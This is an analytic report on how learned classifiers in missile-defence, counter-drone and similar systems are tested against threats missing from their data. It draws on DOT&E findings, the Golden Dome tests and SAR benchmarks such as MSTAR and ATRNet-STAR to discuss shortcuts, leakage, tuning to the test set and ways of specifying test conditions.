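# Testing learned components of defensive systems against unseen threats

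## Learned components in defensive systems and the threats their tests leave out

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour engineers have fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. Missile defence, counter-drone, collision-avoidance and intrusion-detection systems increasingly rely on such components. In missile defence and counter-drone work, they help sort threats from everything else in radar and camera returns. In collision avoidance they pick out obstacles, and in intrusion detection they separate attacks on a computer network from ordinary traffic. Each system has to be tested before it goes into use, but an opponent may use threats that the testers did not have. Testers can only use recordings, targets that a range can buy or build, and models of weapons that intelligence services already understand.

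An unseen threat is one absent from both the training data and the test data. It can be a new type of weapon, a familiar type in unfamiliar conditions, or a change that an opponent makes in reaction to the defence. A component may score very well on every threat in its test set and still fail on an unseen one, and no one could predict that failure from the score alone. How much such a failure matters depends on the component's role in the system and the consequences of its mistakes.

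### The engagement chain

In June 2025 the US Army tested new software for Patriot, its mobile air and missile defence system, against a manoeuvring surrogate target. The target stood in for an aircraft or cruise missile and carried electronic attack equipment, which jams or deceives radar. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of the fiscal year 2025 report by the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that reports independently on US weapon tests, lists what Patriot did as search, detect, track, classify, engage and kill. With the choice of a weapon added between classifying and engaging, the list fits most systems that shoot at things in the air.

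In a hypothetical case, a cruise missile flies low towards a port on a working day, with airliners overhead, a police helicopter near the harbour and gulls over the water. The system must first distinguish real objects from noise, waves and weather. A learned detector often does this on camera or infrared images, where nobody can specify in advance what every object will look like. If it misses the missile, the later steps cannot respond until the missile is detected again, when it is closer and less time remains. If it reports a gull, it uses some radar time and operator attention, and a few hundred gulls can exhaust both.

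Tracking joins successive detections into the path of one object and predicts where that object will go next. A tracker can do much of this with equations of motion, and a learned component may help match new detections to existing paths. If the tracker loses the missile, an interceptor flies to empty sky. If the paths of the missile and the helicopter cross on the radar and the tracker swaps them, it labels the helicopter as the missile from then on.

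Classification labels each track as, for example, a missile, airliner, drone, bird or friend. Learned components suit this step best because it is hard to write rules that distinguish a small aircraft from a cruise missile on radar. In ballistic missile defence, classification includes discrimination, the task of finding the warhead among spent rocket stages, debris and possibly decoys. A classification error can let a missile through or make an airliner a target. Most classifiers output a score, and the people who set up the system choose the threshold above which it treats a track as hostile. Lowering the threshold lets fewer threats through but puts more harmless aircraft at risk. If the classifier gives a new kind of missile and light aircraft similar scores, no threshold will reliably separate them.

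Weapon assignment ranks the threats and matches each one to an interceptor, a gun, a laser or a jammer. Mistakes waste scarce weapons on the wrong objects and leave none for the next wave. They also cost money. In the U.S. Army's *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future*, an official prefers a laser to firing a $2 million missile at an inexpensive drone. A poor choice can also hurt bystanders if the weapon affects a wide area and a harmless boat is next to the real target.

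During engagement, the system guides the weapon to the target and then checks the result. A learned component may steer an interceptor's seeker (the sensor in its nose) in the last seconds, or judge from images whether the target has been destroyed. If the seeker locks onto the wrong object, the interceptor can hit a friendly aircraft even when the decision made on the ground was correct. If the component wrongly reports that the target was destroyed, nobody fires a second shot, and if it wrongly reports that the target survived, the battery wastes another interceptor.

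Officials expect to use artificial intelligence in several of these steps at once in Golden Dome, the planned US shield against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) reports that Gen. Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told an audience in Huntsville, Alabama, in August 2026 that it needs AI to combine sensor data, pick the best weapon for each threat, close the fire-control loop (the cycle from sensor data to a guided shot) and assess the damage. Operators are to choose how much of the process runs automatically, from none to all of it, and Guetlein expects them to move towards full automation as a fight speeds up. Full automation makes a classification error more dangerous because it removes the operator who might notice that a supposed missile is following an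 airline route.

Hitting the wrong object is a practical worry. Laser Wars' *Pentagon Demonstrates Laser Weapons for Hegseth* reports that the US military's first acknowledged kill with a laser, at the Mexican border in February 2026, was friendly fire. The article gives no cause, so the incident is not evidence against a learned component in particular. A month later, the military and the Federal Aviation Administration tested a high-energy laser over a weekend at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon, FAA test counter-drone laser weapon in New Mexico*, says the test was meant to advance the safe use of counter-drone systems inside the United States.

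Because the steps run in sequence, their success rates multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five steps succeeds 98 per cent of the time, given that the one before it succeeded. The whole chain stops about 90 per cent of threats (0.98 to the fifth power is 0.904). If a new kind of missile lowers the classifier's success rate to 60 per cent and changes nothing else, the chain stops about 55 per cent. A team that had tested only familiar missiles would have measured a rate near 90 per cent and had no sign that it could fall to 55. If the chain failed in a test, the team would still have to find out which step caused the failure.

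Collision avoidance and intrusion detection follow the same sequence except for the last step. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system ends in a manoeuvre, so a false alarm causes a needless turn or climb, which can be dangerous close to the ground or in heavy traffic. An intrusion-detection system ends in an alert or a block. If it misses an intruder, the intruder can stay in the network, while false alarms cut off legitimate users or overwhelm analysts with alerts.

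### Three kinds of novelty

Training examples come from particular threats, sensors, places and seasons, and somebody assigns their labels. The training distribution is the process that produces these examples, including how often it produces each kind. Formally, it is a probability distribution *p*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the sensor input and *y* the correct label. Engineers adjust the component *f* until its average error on samples from *p* is low. If they hold back some samples and measure the error on those, they get a fair estimate of the error on further samples from *p*. They can apply that estimate to a different distribution *q* only if they can argue that *q* resembles *p* in the respects that affect *f*'s error.

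An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source or process than the training data. Whether an input is OOD depends on the particular training set, so an ordinary object can be OOD for a component that has never had an example of it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a study of testing for the US Air Force, uses the term similarly and gives the example that a model with no training data from below-freezing conditions will not be accurate in them. That is too general, since some models work well enough in the cold, but nobody can tell which ones without cold-weather data. The chapter also describes slower changes, which it calls distribution shift, such as dirt building up on a sensor, the landscape changing in satellite images, or a software update altering the sensor's output.

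The weather example shows a known threat in new conditions. A counter-drone system trained through one summer must detect the same model of drone over snow. The correct label is still "drone", but the drone and its background look different. The set of labels *y* stays the same, while the inputs *x* that go with each label shift. Testers can address this directly by buying the drone and flying it in winter.

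A new type of threat is harder to prepare for because the component has no label for it. For example, a classifier may be trained on ballistic missiles, which follow largely predictable arcs once their motors burn out, and then encounter a hypersonic glide vehicle, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound and manoeuvres within the atmosphere. A classifier with a fixed list of labels has to return one of them, and it may return the wrong one with a high score. Preparing it for the new type requires data from real flights. DOT&E records that the US Missile Defense Agency joined Army and Navy hypersonic flights in December 2024 and April 2025 and took part in another experiment in January 2025. The agency wanted the data partly for future detection and tracking algorithms. However, those were American vehicles, and testers can fly a likeness of an opponent's new weapon only after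 somebody has learned enough about it to build one.

An opponent's reaction differs from both because the defence itself causes it. Suppose the operators of a drone force notice which of their drones come back, and change the paint or the way the drones fly until more of them do. The distribution *q* now depends on *f*. The National Academies chapter discusses camouflage, concealment and deception, and points out that an adversary can make a component misclassify an object by altering the environment, without breaking into any computer. Unlike the arrival of winter, this change would not have happened without the detector, and retraining the detector gives the opponent a reason to change again. A test before deployment cannot include recordings of the reaction, because the opponent has not reacted yet.

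Real threats can combine these kinds. For example, a state may develop a new type of missile because existing defences stop the old type, and may first use it in weather that no range test has included.

### What missile defence tests have covered

The clearest public account of what official tests cover comes from missile defence. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system fires interceptors at long-range missiles in mid-flight. DOT&E concludes that the system has demonstrated a capability to defend US territory against "a small number of ballistic missile threats employing simple countermeasures", with ranges above 3,000 kilometres, when the full network of sensors supports it. Countermeasures are whatever an attacker adds to a missile to confuse the defence. This conclusion does not establish whether the system would succeed or fail against a large attack or elaborate countermeasures.

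The regional systems have a similar record. DOT&E reports that they have demonstrated a defence against small numbers of medium- and intermediate-range missiles and against representative raids of short-range missiles (attacks by several missiles at once). Aegis, the Navy's ship- and land-based system, has intercepted targets whose parts separate in simple and complex ways, but its flight tests and simulations have not covered all the threat types, threat features and raid sizes that planners expect. The Army's THAAD system, which intercepts missiles late in their flight, still needs tests in more complex conditions and raids.

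Two DOT&E findings explain much of this. Since fiscal year 2021, the office has noted that adversaries develop threats faster than the United States develops flight-test targets and detailed threat models for ground tests. A target that accurately copies a missile may therefore be a generation behind by the time it flies. The office also finds gaps in the independent accreditation of simulations meant to replace missing flights, and it recommends targets with adjustable features. Since its fiscal year 2022 report, it has also said that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to show a specific new capability rather than for operational realism. By contrast, a January 2023 Pentagon directive, quoted in the National Academies chapter, has DOT&E evaluate whether the autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons it oversees have met standards for testing in realistic conditions, including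 what an adversary might do.

Several flights in fiscal year 2025 were examples of capability tests. In December 2024 the Aegis system on Guam, working with a new radar, intercepted a medium-range target, the first intercept from the island. In March 2025 an Aegis system detected and tracked a manoeuvring hypersonic target, then simulated an engagement. In June a new long-range radar tracked a target representing an intercontinental missile and passed the data to the homeland defence system, which simulated the intercept. Each test showed that something worked for the first time, but none was meant to find out how the system copes with a missile unlike those its builders had in mind. The Patriot test in June came closer to doing so, because its target manoeuvred and used jamming.

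Combat has filled some of the gaps in range testing. During the 12-day war between Iran and Israel and in the defence against Houthi missiles, US systems met weapons that no test planner had selected. The Missile Defense Agency analysed the systems' performance at length, and DOT&E calls the analysis highly valuable, including for identifying features that the test programme should add. Patriot batteries have also fought in Ukraine, but DOT&E has no access to the Army's data for assessing their performance. Combat data are also limited to the opponents fought and the weapons they chose to fire.

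These assessments cover whole systems, including radars, command networks, interceptors and the people who operate them. DOT&E does not assess learned components separately or say which parts of these systems are learned. For example, its table of tests includes an upgrade called Advanced Object Classification for an early-warning radar at Clear, but does not indicate whether engineers trained the classifier on data or wrote its rules. The chapter therefore cannot show that learned components do badly against complex threats. It is still relevant to them because a component inside a system faces only the threats that the system faces. If flight tests use few countermeasures and small raids, the system's classifiers are tested only under those conditions. Engineers can read hand-written rules to work out how they will handle an unusual input, but this is seldom practical for a large learned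 component, so evaluating one depends more on tests.

### The Golden Dome tests of 2026

In June 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that the first milestone test of Golden Dome had been a full success. In a statement carried by NDTV Profit (2026), he said a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat (DDAD) had autonomously cued, targeted and eliminated the incoming threats with the help of directed energy, meaning lasers or microwaves. He said the test defeated every threat and that he had watched it stop drones and cruise missiles. Laser Wars' *US Military Awards Joint Laser Weapon System Contracts* dates the White Sands demonstration to 23 June, and Defense Daily's *Without Reconciliation, 'There Is No Golden Dome Because There Is No Funding'* (2026) gives the same day for Hegseth's announcement. Some reports date the event to 24 June, the date of his post in Indian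 time.

The June test was the second, despite Hegseth's wording. Guetlein told reporters in August that an earlier test had hit its target in the autumn of 2025, but that he could not discuss the particulars. He said the June test put more threats in the air than any previous test at White Sands and met every objective he had set, but he did not say how many threats there were. OKDIARIO's *The U.S. just ran the first test of its Golden Dome shield* (2026) likewise noted that the Pentagon had not immediately released the number of targets. People outside the programme therefore cannot turn "every threat" into a success rate. They also have no description of the targets, so they cannot tell how much the targets differed from one another or from whatever the software's developers had worked with.

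The programme describes the tests' purpose more modestly than the announcement did. Lt. Gen. Brian Gibson, its vice director, said in late August that the two tests were meant to validate software and the links that carry data from sensors to weapons. He added, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), that they were also meant to stress the ranges by being the biggest yet. A test can be that large without including unfamiliar threats. Large numbers of drones put a heavy load on the network and the weapon-assignment software, which is a hard and useful test of both, even if the classifier has handled every drone model many times before.

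It is unclear whether DDAD's targeting software is learned. Hegseth called the system autonomous, but a program made entirely of written rules can also be autonomous. Guetlein described AI as a foundation of Golden Dome, but he was referring to the architecture as a whole. Neither of them, nor Gibson, says in these press accounts that the software that picked the targets in June was trained on data. The June result is evidence about an integrated system against drones and cruise missiles, and any claim about learned components based on it would be a guess.

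### Why tests stay simple

Cost is the most obvious reason. A live missile defence test uses up a target and usually an interceptor, and takes up the time of ships, aircraft and crews. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Northrop Grumman demonstrates simulation technology for integrated missile defense* presents digital models of hypersonic vehicles and decoys as a way to rely less on costly live testing. Adding threats to a test makes it more expensive, and so does varying them, because each new kind of target must be designed and shown to resemble the real weapon.

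Test space and equipment are also limited, and DOT&E calls for more long-range flight corridors and more mobile equipment to collect data. In December 2024, it disapproved a version of the Missile Defense Agency's master test plan because the plan lacked flight-test resources. The agency has since received full funding to replace one major test ship and partial funding for a second, but it does not expect the ships to be fully operational until fiscal years 2030 and 2031. Range safety also rules out flying an airliner past a live intercept to check whether the system would wrongly engage it, so live tests provide less evidence about how the system treats harmless aircraft than about how it treats targets.

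Secrecy also makes realistic tests harder to run. Much of what a government knows about an opponent's missiles is classified, which limits who can build the targets and who can check them. Foreign sensors can observe a flight test, so the tests that would help the defender learn most about a weakness could also expose it to the opponent.

There is still a good case for simple tests, at least at the start. When a test with twenty kinds of target and heavy jamming fails, the fault may lie in the radar, a data link, the classifier or the interceptor, and the test may not reveal which. A test with one familiar target has fewer possible causes of failure, and a component that fails it does not yet need a harder test. It also costs less to discover a broken data link before an expensive surrogate is in the air. Although DOT&E complains about realism, it credits a preliminary event before the current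 ground-test campaign with exposing many integration problems before formal testing began, and it describes the simulated hypersonic engagement as a rehearsal for a planned live intercept. The competition for Golden Dome's space-based interceptors also starts with simpler tests. Guetlein set out its four gates in August: design and component tests, a build that can go into space, proof that it works there, and proof that it works within the wider architecture.

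The argument holds only if harder tests follow before anyone relies on the system. Gibson says they will, and that the programme wants to "learn where failure is". There is little time for them, since the first delivery is due in the summer of 2028. Guetlein has promised a major test every year until then, and Defense Daily reports that he calls the June test a fraction of what the programme plans to deliver by that date. The next test, due in 2027, is to be more complex, if Congress provides the money.

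## What a benchmark score shows about threats outside the benchmark

Live tests are too few and too expensive to be the main way of measuring a learned component, so developers mostly use recordings. A benchmark is a fixed collection of recordings with correct labels, divided into training and test parts, so that different teams can compare results. The result is usually a single number, such as 99 per cent of test images classified correctly.

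### What the score estimates

A benchmark score estimates how often the classifier will be right about new images taken with the same sensor, of the same places and objects in the same proportions. Applying the score to operational use assumes that the mix of cases will be the same and that the classifier will be as accurate on each kind of case as it was in the test. If *a*<sub>g</sub> is the accuracy on cases of kind *g* and *q*<sub>g</sub> is the share of those cases in use, the overall accuracy in use is the sum of *q*<sub>g</sub> × *a*<sub>g</sub> over all kinds. If only the shares differ from the benchmark, testers can correct the score by weighting the measured accuracies by the shares they expect, but they can't do this for an unseen threat because they haven't measured the classifier's accuracy on it.

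Suppose a classifier scores 99 per cent on a benchmark, and a tenth of the objects in a raid are of kinds missing from the benchmark, while the rest resemble it. The classifier's accuracy in the raid could be anything from 89.1 per cent, if it gets every unfamiliar object wrong, to 99.1 per cent, if it gets them all right. Adding a million benchmark images of the same kinds would make the 99 per cent estimate more precise, but the range would still be ten points wide.

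### MSTAR and the grass around the vehicles

Radar target recognition has the best-documented case of a benchmark score that meant less than it seemed to. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a detailed image of the ground from echoes collected along a flight path. For more than 25 years, the field's main benchmark has been MSTAR, a public set of SAR images of ten military vehicles that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released in the late 1990s. In the standard test, the training images are taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17 degrees and the test images at 15 degrees. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists MSTAR scores ranging from 90 per cent for a 2001 method to 99.95 per cent for a 2025 method.

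Every vehicle in MSTAR stood on flat grassland, and each image includes some of the surrounding ground, called clutter. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a modern image classifier on MSTAR images with the middle blanked out. Each image was 128 pixels wide and the blank square was 96, which left a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide. The classifier identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It reached 99.1 per cent on complete images and 98.5 per cent when it had only a central square containing the vehicle. Either the vehicle or the clutter is therefore enough for a score far above chance.

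Shaya reports that Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by exploiting clutter shared between the training and test images, and that they warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. Researchers continued to use the benchmark despite these findings.

The blanked images show that the clutter contains enough information to identify the vehicles. They do not show that a classifier trained on complete images uses it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, examined that question with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Here the players are three regions of the image: the target *t*, its radar shadow *s* and the clutter *c*. The researchers replaced different combinations of regions with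 faint noise and recorded *v*, the classifier's output for the correct label, each time. The Shapley value of the clutter is the average change in *v* when the clutter is restored, over all the orders in which the regions could be restored:

φ(*c*) = ⅓[*v*(*c*) − *v*(∅)] + ⅙[*v*(*c*,*t*) − *v*(*t*)] + ⅙[*v*(*c*,*s*) − *v*(*s*)] + ⅓[*v*(*c*,*t*,*s*) − *v*(*t*,*s*)]

Across eight networks with test scores between 93 and 98 per cent, clutter accounted for 27 to 50 per cent of the total contribution. The network with the highest test score, 98.2 per cent, also had the largest clutter share. Clutter contributes partly because the ratio of a vehicle's brightness to that of its surroundings varies by vehicle type, in nearly the same way in the training and test images. When Li and colleagues randomised this ratio, the clutter share fell, but the larger networks still used the clutter's texture.

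Researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label within the benchmark but isn't part of the object. A shortcut raises the score as long as the test images share it, so nobody can detect it from the score alone. It shows up in controls like Shaya's, which remove the object and test whether accuracy falls to chance.

### ATRNet-STAR under changed conditions

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATRNet-STAR*, set out to replace MSTAR with a harder dataset. They commissioned drone flights over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The radar used two frequency bands and four depression angles. The dataset has about 97,000 distinct images, each supplied in two coordinate systems, for a stated total of 194,324. The benchmark has an ordinary random split and several splits in which one condition differs between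 training and testing. The table gives the best score among ten classifiers on each split; random guessing would score 2.5 per cent.

| What differs between training and test images | Training images | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 68,091 | 96.4% |
| Radar band | 27,711 | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 24,361 | 84.6% |
| Depression angle: 15° in training, 30° to 60° in the test | 24,361 | 43.1% |
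| Scene: simple in training, cluttered in the test | 19,584 | 33.6% |
| Direction of view: 0–60° in training, the rest in the test | 18,636 | 29.0% |

The harder splits also have fewer training images, which could explain part of the fall. It cannot explain most of the fall, because the new-band split has a similar number of images and loses only seven points. For depression angle, Shaya controlled for this by giving every classifier the same number of training images. Accuracy averaged 57 per cent when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees.

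Collecting images in five settings did not remove the background shortcut. On the random split, Shaya's classifier identified 63.3 per cent of the vehicles even when they were blanked out of the images. On the scene split, a classifier trained on complete images from the two simple scenes scored 96.8 per cent on other images from those scenes and 22.8 per cent on the three cluttered ones. Another classifier, trained and tested with most of the background removed, scored 30.8 per cent on the cluttered scenes. The background therefore lowered accuracy there by about eight points, which is good evidence that the classifier trained on complete images relied on it.

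However, eight points is a small part of a 74-point fall. The shortcut may account for more than that, because the visible square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box measured 45, which left some ground around each vehicle. Even so, much of the loss probably has other causes. In the cluttered scenes, buildings and trees block the radar's view and add echoes of their own, so even a classifier that ignored the ground completely would still receive different images of the vehicle. These are also parked civilian vehicles, so the size of the fall is weak evidence about missiles or drones.

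### The Air Force experiment of 2021

In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described a similar failure in an experimental program meant to find missiles. As Defense One reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 percent.

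In Simpson's account, the 90 per cent is the program's own confidence in its answers, not a test result, so the figures do not show a fall in accuracy from 90 per cent to 25. The article says that the program performed well under perfect conditions but gives no score for them. It also does not give the number of images, the training data, the definition of a correct answer or the method for calculating confidence. Military Times later described the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", a phrase that does not appear in the original article.

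Because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, the comparison cannot show which of them caused the poor performance. Simpson blamed the training data. The ATRNet-STAR results make his account more believable, since they show losses of this size from a change of angle alone, using data that anyone can check. The Air Force case is still an anecdote, and its 25 per cent figure is not a sound basis for predicting how another system will perform.

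### Leakage, tuning and averages

Shortcuts are not the only reason a good score can mislead, and the controls that reveal them will not catch the other common problems.

Leakage, in which information about the test images gets into the training data, can inflate a benchmark score. The random split of ATRNet-STAR probably has a lot of it. The radar recorded four polarisations, and the benchmark counts each as a separate image. If 70 per cent of the images are randomly assigned to training, the chance that they include at least one of the other three polarisations of a given test image is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent. Shaya also warns that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. A classifier can therefore do well by matching a test image to an almost identical training image. This may also be why changing the polarisation reduces accuracy so little, since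 the test images show the same vehicles in the same places.

Testers can look for leakage by finding the closest training image to each test image and checking whether accuracy is higher where the match is very close. They can also split the data by group, keeping every image from one flight or site on the same side, and see how far the score falls. A fall does not prove leakage, because a new site may be harder, but the grouped score is the safer guide to how the classifier will do at a new site.

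Repeated tuning against the same test set is harder to detect. Suppose a team tries 100 versions of a classifier, each with a true accuracy of 98 per cent, on the 3,203 test images in Shaya's version of MSTAR. Each score has a standard error of √(0.98 × 0.02 / 3,203), or about 0.25 percentage points. If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 100 will score about 98.6 per cent, although it is no better than the rest. Real versions share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

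Even a small effect matters when scores are this close together. Three of the highest scores listed by Zhou and colleagues are 99.58, 99.59 and 99.64 per cent. On 3,203 images, the lowest and highest of these differ by about two images. Zhou and colleagues conclude that high scores often reflect optimisation for the dataset rather than practical performance. Researchers have also had many chances to tune to MSTAR. Liu and colleagues report that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on it, and that it has more than 50 experimental configurations to choose from.

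An evaluator can detect this kind of tuning by collecting a fresh test set from the same source and checking whether the score drops, but not from the old test set alone. Keeping the test labels secret and restricting how often developers may submit can limit the problem.

Even when a test is clean, an average score can hide failure on rare threats or conditions. A classifier that scores 99.9 per cent can mislabel every example of a missile that makes up one in a thousand test objects. ATRNet-STAR reports a less extreme case. SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images of many kinds, scored 19.5 per cent across the cluttered scenes but only 2.7 per cent in woodland, which is close to guessing. Woodland makes up about 5 per cent of those test images, so even a perfect score there would have raised the average by only about five points.

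A further experiment by Shaya shows that an average score can look acceptable even when a classifier fails almost completely on a few types. The classifier was trained on images of 30 vehicle types at depression angles of both 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten other types at 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees, it identified 68.6 per cent of the images of the 30 types and 9.0 per cent of the images of the other ten. With equal numbers of images of each type, the average would be about 54 per cent.

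Accuracy on the ten types was lower than the 22.4 per cent achieved when no vehicle had training images at 60 degrees. The classifier had apparently learned to associate the look of a 60-degree image with the 30 types it had seen at that angle, and it gave 89.5 per cent of the images of the other ten types one of those 30 labels. Adding data on some threats can therefore make a defensive system worse at recognising others.

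Testers can expose such failures by reporting a separate score for each threat and each condition, along with a table showing which labels the classifier confuses. They can also weight errors by how serious they are, since mistaking a cruise missile for a light aircraft matters more than confusing two models of drone. Rare threats will have few test examples, so their separate scores will be uncertain. The overall average relies on the same few examples for those threats but hides the uncertainty.

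### Whether a better score means better performance elsewhere

The best defence of benchmarks is that the ranking of classifiers holds even when their scores fall under new conditions. In 2021 Miller and colleagues reported that accuracy on new data often rises in line with accuracy on old data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line, but Teney and colleagues, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) and Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) have since published counter-examples. If the pattern held for weapons, a buyer could expect the classifier with the best benchmark score to be the best available against unseen threats.

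ATRNet-STAR shows both outcomes in one dataset. Spearman's rank correlation can be used to compare how its ten classifiers rank on the random split with how they rank on each other split. A value of 1 means identical order, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed order. The scores published by Liu and colleagues give correlations of 0.92 for both a new band and new depression angles, 0.85 for new polarisations, 0.10 for new scenes and −0.24 for new directions of view.

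Ten classifiers are too few for precise figures, and two of the ten use a different form of radar data. Without those two, the correlation is 0.40 for new scenes and −0.10 for new directions of view. HDANet, which came fifth on the random split, was the best on new scenes, and ViT, which came last on the random split with 76.4 per cent, was the best on new directions.

The ranking probably holds when the features that helped on the benchmark also help on new scenes. A classifier that improves by measuring a vehicle's shape more accurately should do better on both old and new scenes, but if it improves by learning the background, what it learned lowers its accuracy when the background changes. HDANet was also trained to separate the vehicle from its surroundings, which may be why it did comparatively well when the surroundings changed.

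To rely on a benchmark's ranking of classifiers when facing a new threat, a tester has to know that the threat does not change the useful features. Nobody knows this about an unseen threat, so the argument for relying on the ranking is weakest where a tester of defensive systems needs it most. An opponent who finds out which features the classifiers depend on can change those first.

A ranking also doesn't show whether the best classifier is good enough. When the depression angle changed, the ten classifiers stayed in nearly the same order, but even the best was wrong more than half the time. A buyer could reasonably have used the benchmark to choose among them, but would have had no reason to field any of them.

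### What a benchmark is good for

Benchmark scores are still a sound way to compare models, as long as the test conditions match those of the intended job and the difference between scores is larger than chance and tuning could produce. Controls make the comparison more informative. In Shaya's tests, SARATR-X and ConvNeXt, a network pretrained on photographs, both scored 99.1 per cent on complete MSTAR images, but with the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2 per cent and ConvNeXt 73.3. These controls take two extra training runs for each setting, one with only the background and one with only the vehicle, and cost very little compared with a live test.

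A fixed benchmark is also useful for regression checks, which test whether a change to a system has broken something that used to work. If a classifier drops from 98 to 95 per cent on the same 3,203 images after retraining, it has made about 96 more mistakes, and engineers can look at each one. These checks matter most when a team has retrained a component for a new threat and needs to know whether it still recognises the old ones.

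A benchmark score is usually stronger evidence that a classifier will fail against unseen threats than that it will succeed. If a counter-drone classifier misses a fifth of familiar drones in clear weather, and the test labels are correct, there is little point in paying for flight trials against unfamiliar ones. The pass mark should be based on what the job requires, because a cut-off based on rank could reject the classifier that copes best with a change. ViT, for example, coped best with new directions of view, although rejecting it would not have mattered much because it scored only 29 per cent on them.

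## Describing the threats and conditions a test must cover

Testers cannot obtain an unseen threat for a trial, but they can describe a range of possible threats and conditions, including some that no one has recorded, and test the component at chosen points in that range. They should write this description before choosing the data. Otherwise they will start from whatever recordings they can get, and any claim they make about the component will cover only the threats and conditions in those recordings.

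### From a claim to a list of factors

"This classifier works against drones" is too vague to test, because no single failure would contradict it. A testable claim about a classifier at an airport might be that, in daylight and without heavy rain, it identifies at least 90 per cent of drones lighter than 25 kilograms before they come within 500 metres, and mislabels at most one in 10,000 birds and aircraft. The claim should also state whether the 90 per cent is an average across these conditions or a minimum in each, since a buyer who worries about fog needs a claim that holds in fog.

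The team then lists the factors that could change the result. For most air defences, these are the object, its motion, its signature (how it appears to a sensor, such as its radar echo or heat), how many objects arrive together, the environment, the state of the sensors, and the friendly and civilian traffic nearby.

Each factor needs a range. Physics sets some limits whatever the opponent intends. For instance, a battery stores limited energy, so a small electric drone carrying a heavy load cannot also fly far. The range of speeds then determines how much warning the defence gets. If the sensors first detect a drone 2 kilometres away, it arrives in 200 seconds at 10 metres per second and in 50 seconds at 40 metres per second. Intelligence about particular weapons can narrow the ranges, but it is more likely to be wrong than the physical limits are, so the team should keep some runs for the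 wider range.

Next, the team marks which parts of this space its training data cover, which parts only its test data cover, and which parts have no data. The parts without data are specific gaps that the team can try to fill by buying a drone or building a simulation. Finally, the team lists in the plan what the test leaves out, such as drones launched from inside the airport fence, because readers of the test report may otherwise assume that the test included them.

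### Standard and extended conditions in MSTAR

MSTAR, the source of the radar benchmark, began as a programme to build recognisers that could cope with changed conditions. Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996), in *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, list the changes it planned to test. The radar would view each vehicle from every direction and at a range of depression angles and squint angles (how far the radar looks ahead of or behind its own side). Vehicles would also appear with parts such as turrets moved, with different equipment fitted, and partly hidden, and those of the same type would differ from one another. The programme sought a recogniser that could predict a target's appearance in each condition, because one that matches images against stored examples can handle only the conditions those examples cover.

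The MSTAR programme included independent evaluations from early on. *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (Ross and Mossing, 1999) describes three years of them, including how the evaluators selected test conditions.

Researchers who use the public images call the easy case the standard operating condition. In *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016), this means the usual two-degree change in depression angle, with the same individual vehicles in training and testing. Any larger change counts as an extended operating condition, but studies choose different ones. The 2016 study tested four vehicles at a depression angle of 30 degrees, among other changes. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) varied the depression angle and the version of the vehicle, and added noise to the images. The 1996 list included squint and hidden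 vehicles, which the 2025 study did not test, but not noise. A good score "under extended conditions" therefore means little unless the reader knows which conditions the study tested.

The public images also limit what a test can cover. In *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross sorted MSTAR's conditions into those of the target, the sensor and the environment, and counted the images in each combination. Eleven of the 22 individual vehicles are T-72 tanks, and only four of the 22 have images at 30 and 45 degrees. Images of vehicles with moved parts exist only at those steeper angles, so testing a turned turret at 15 degrees is impossible with this dataset. Their list has no category for hidden vehicles. A test plan needs this kind of inventory to show which claims the data cannot support.

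### Design domains and the ISO 21448 grid

Developers of self-driving cars call the described range an operational design domain, the conditions in which they designed the system to work. A domain might be motorways in daylight below a certain speed. Outside it, the car should stop safely or hand control to a driver, and the manufacturer makes no claim about how well it would drive.

ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design cannot handle a situation. It sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves safely in them. For a counter-drone classifier, a familiar quadcopter against a clear sky would be known and safe. The same quadcopter in fog would be known and unsafe if the developers had found that the camera misses it there. A home-built drone that nobody has tested would be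 unknown and safe if the classifier would recognise it, and unknown and unsafe if the classifier would label it a gull.

Developers explore new situations to find unknown hazards. They then remove the known hazards by changing the design or narrowing the domain. They must also show that the remaining unknown hazards pose an acceptably small risk.

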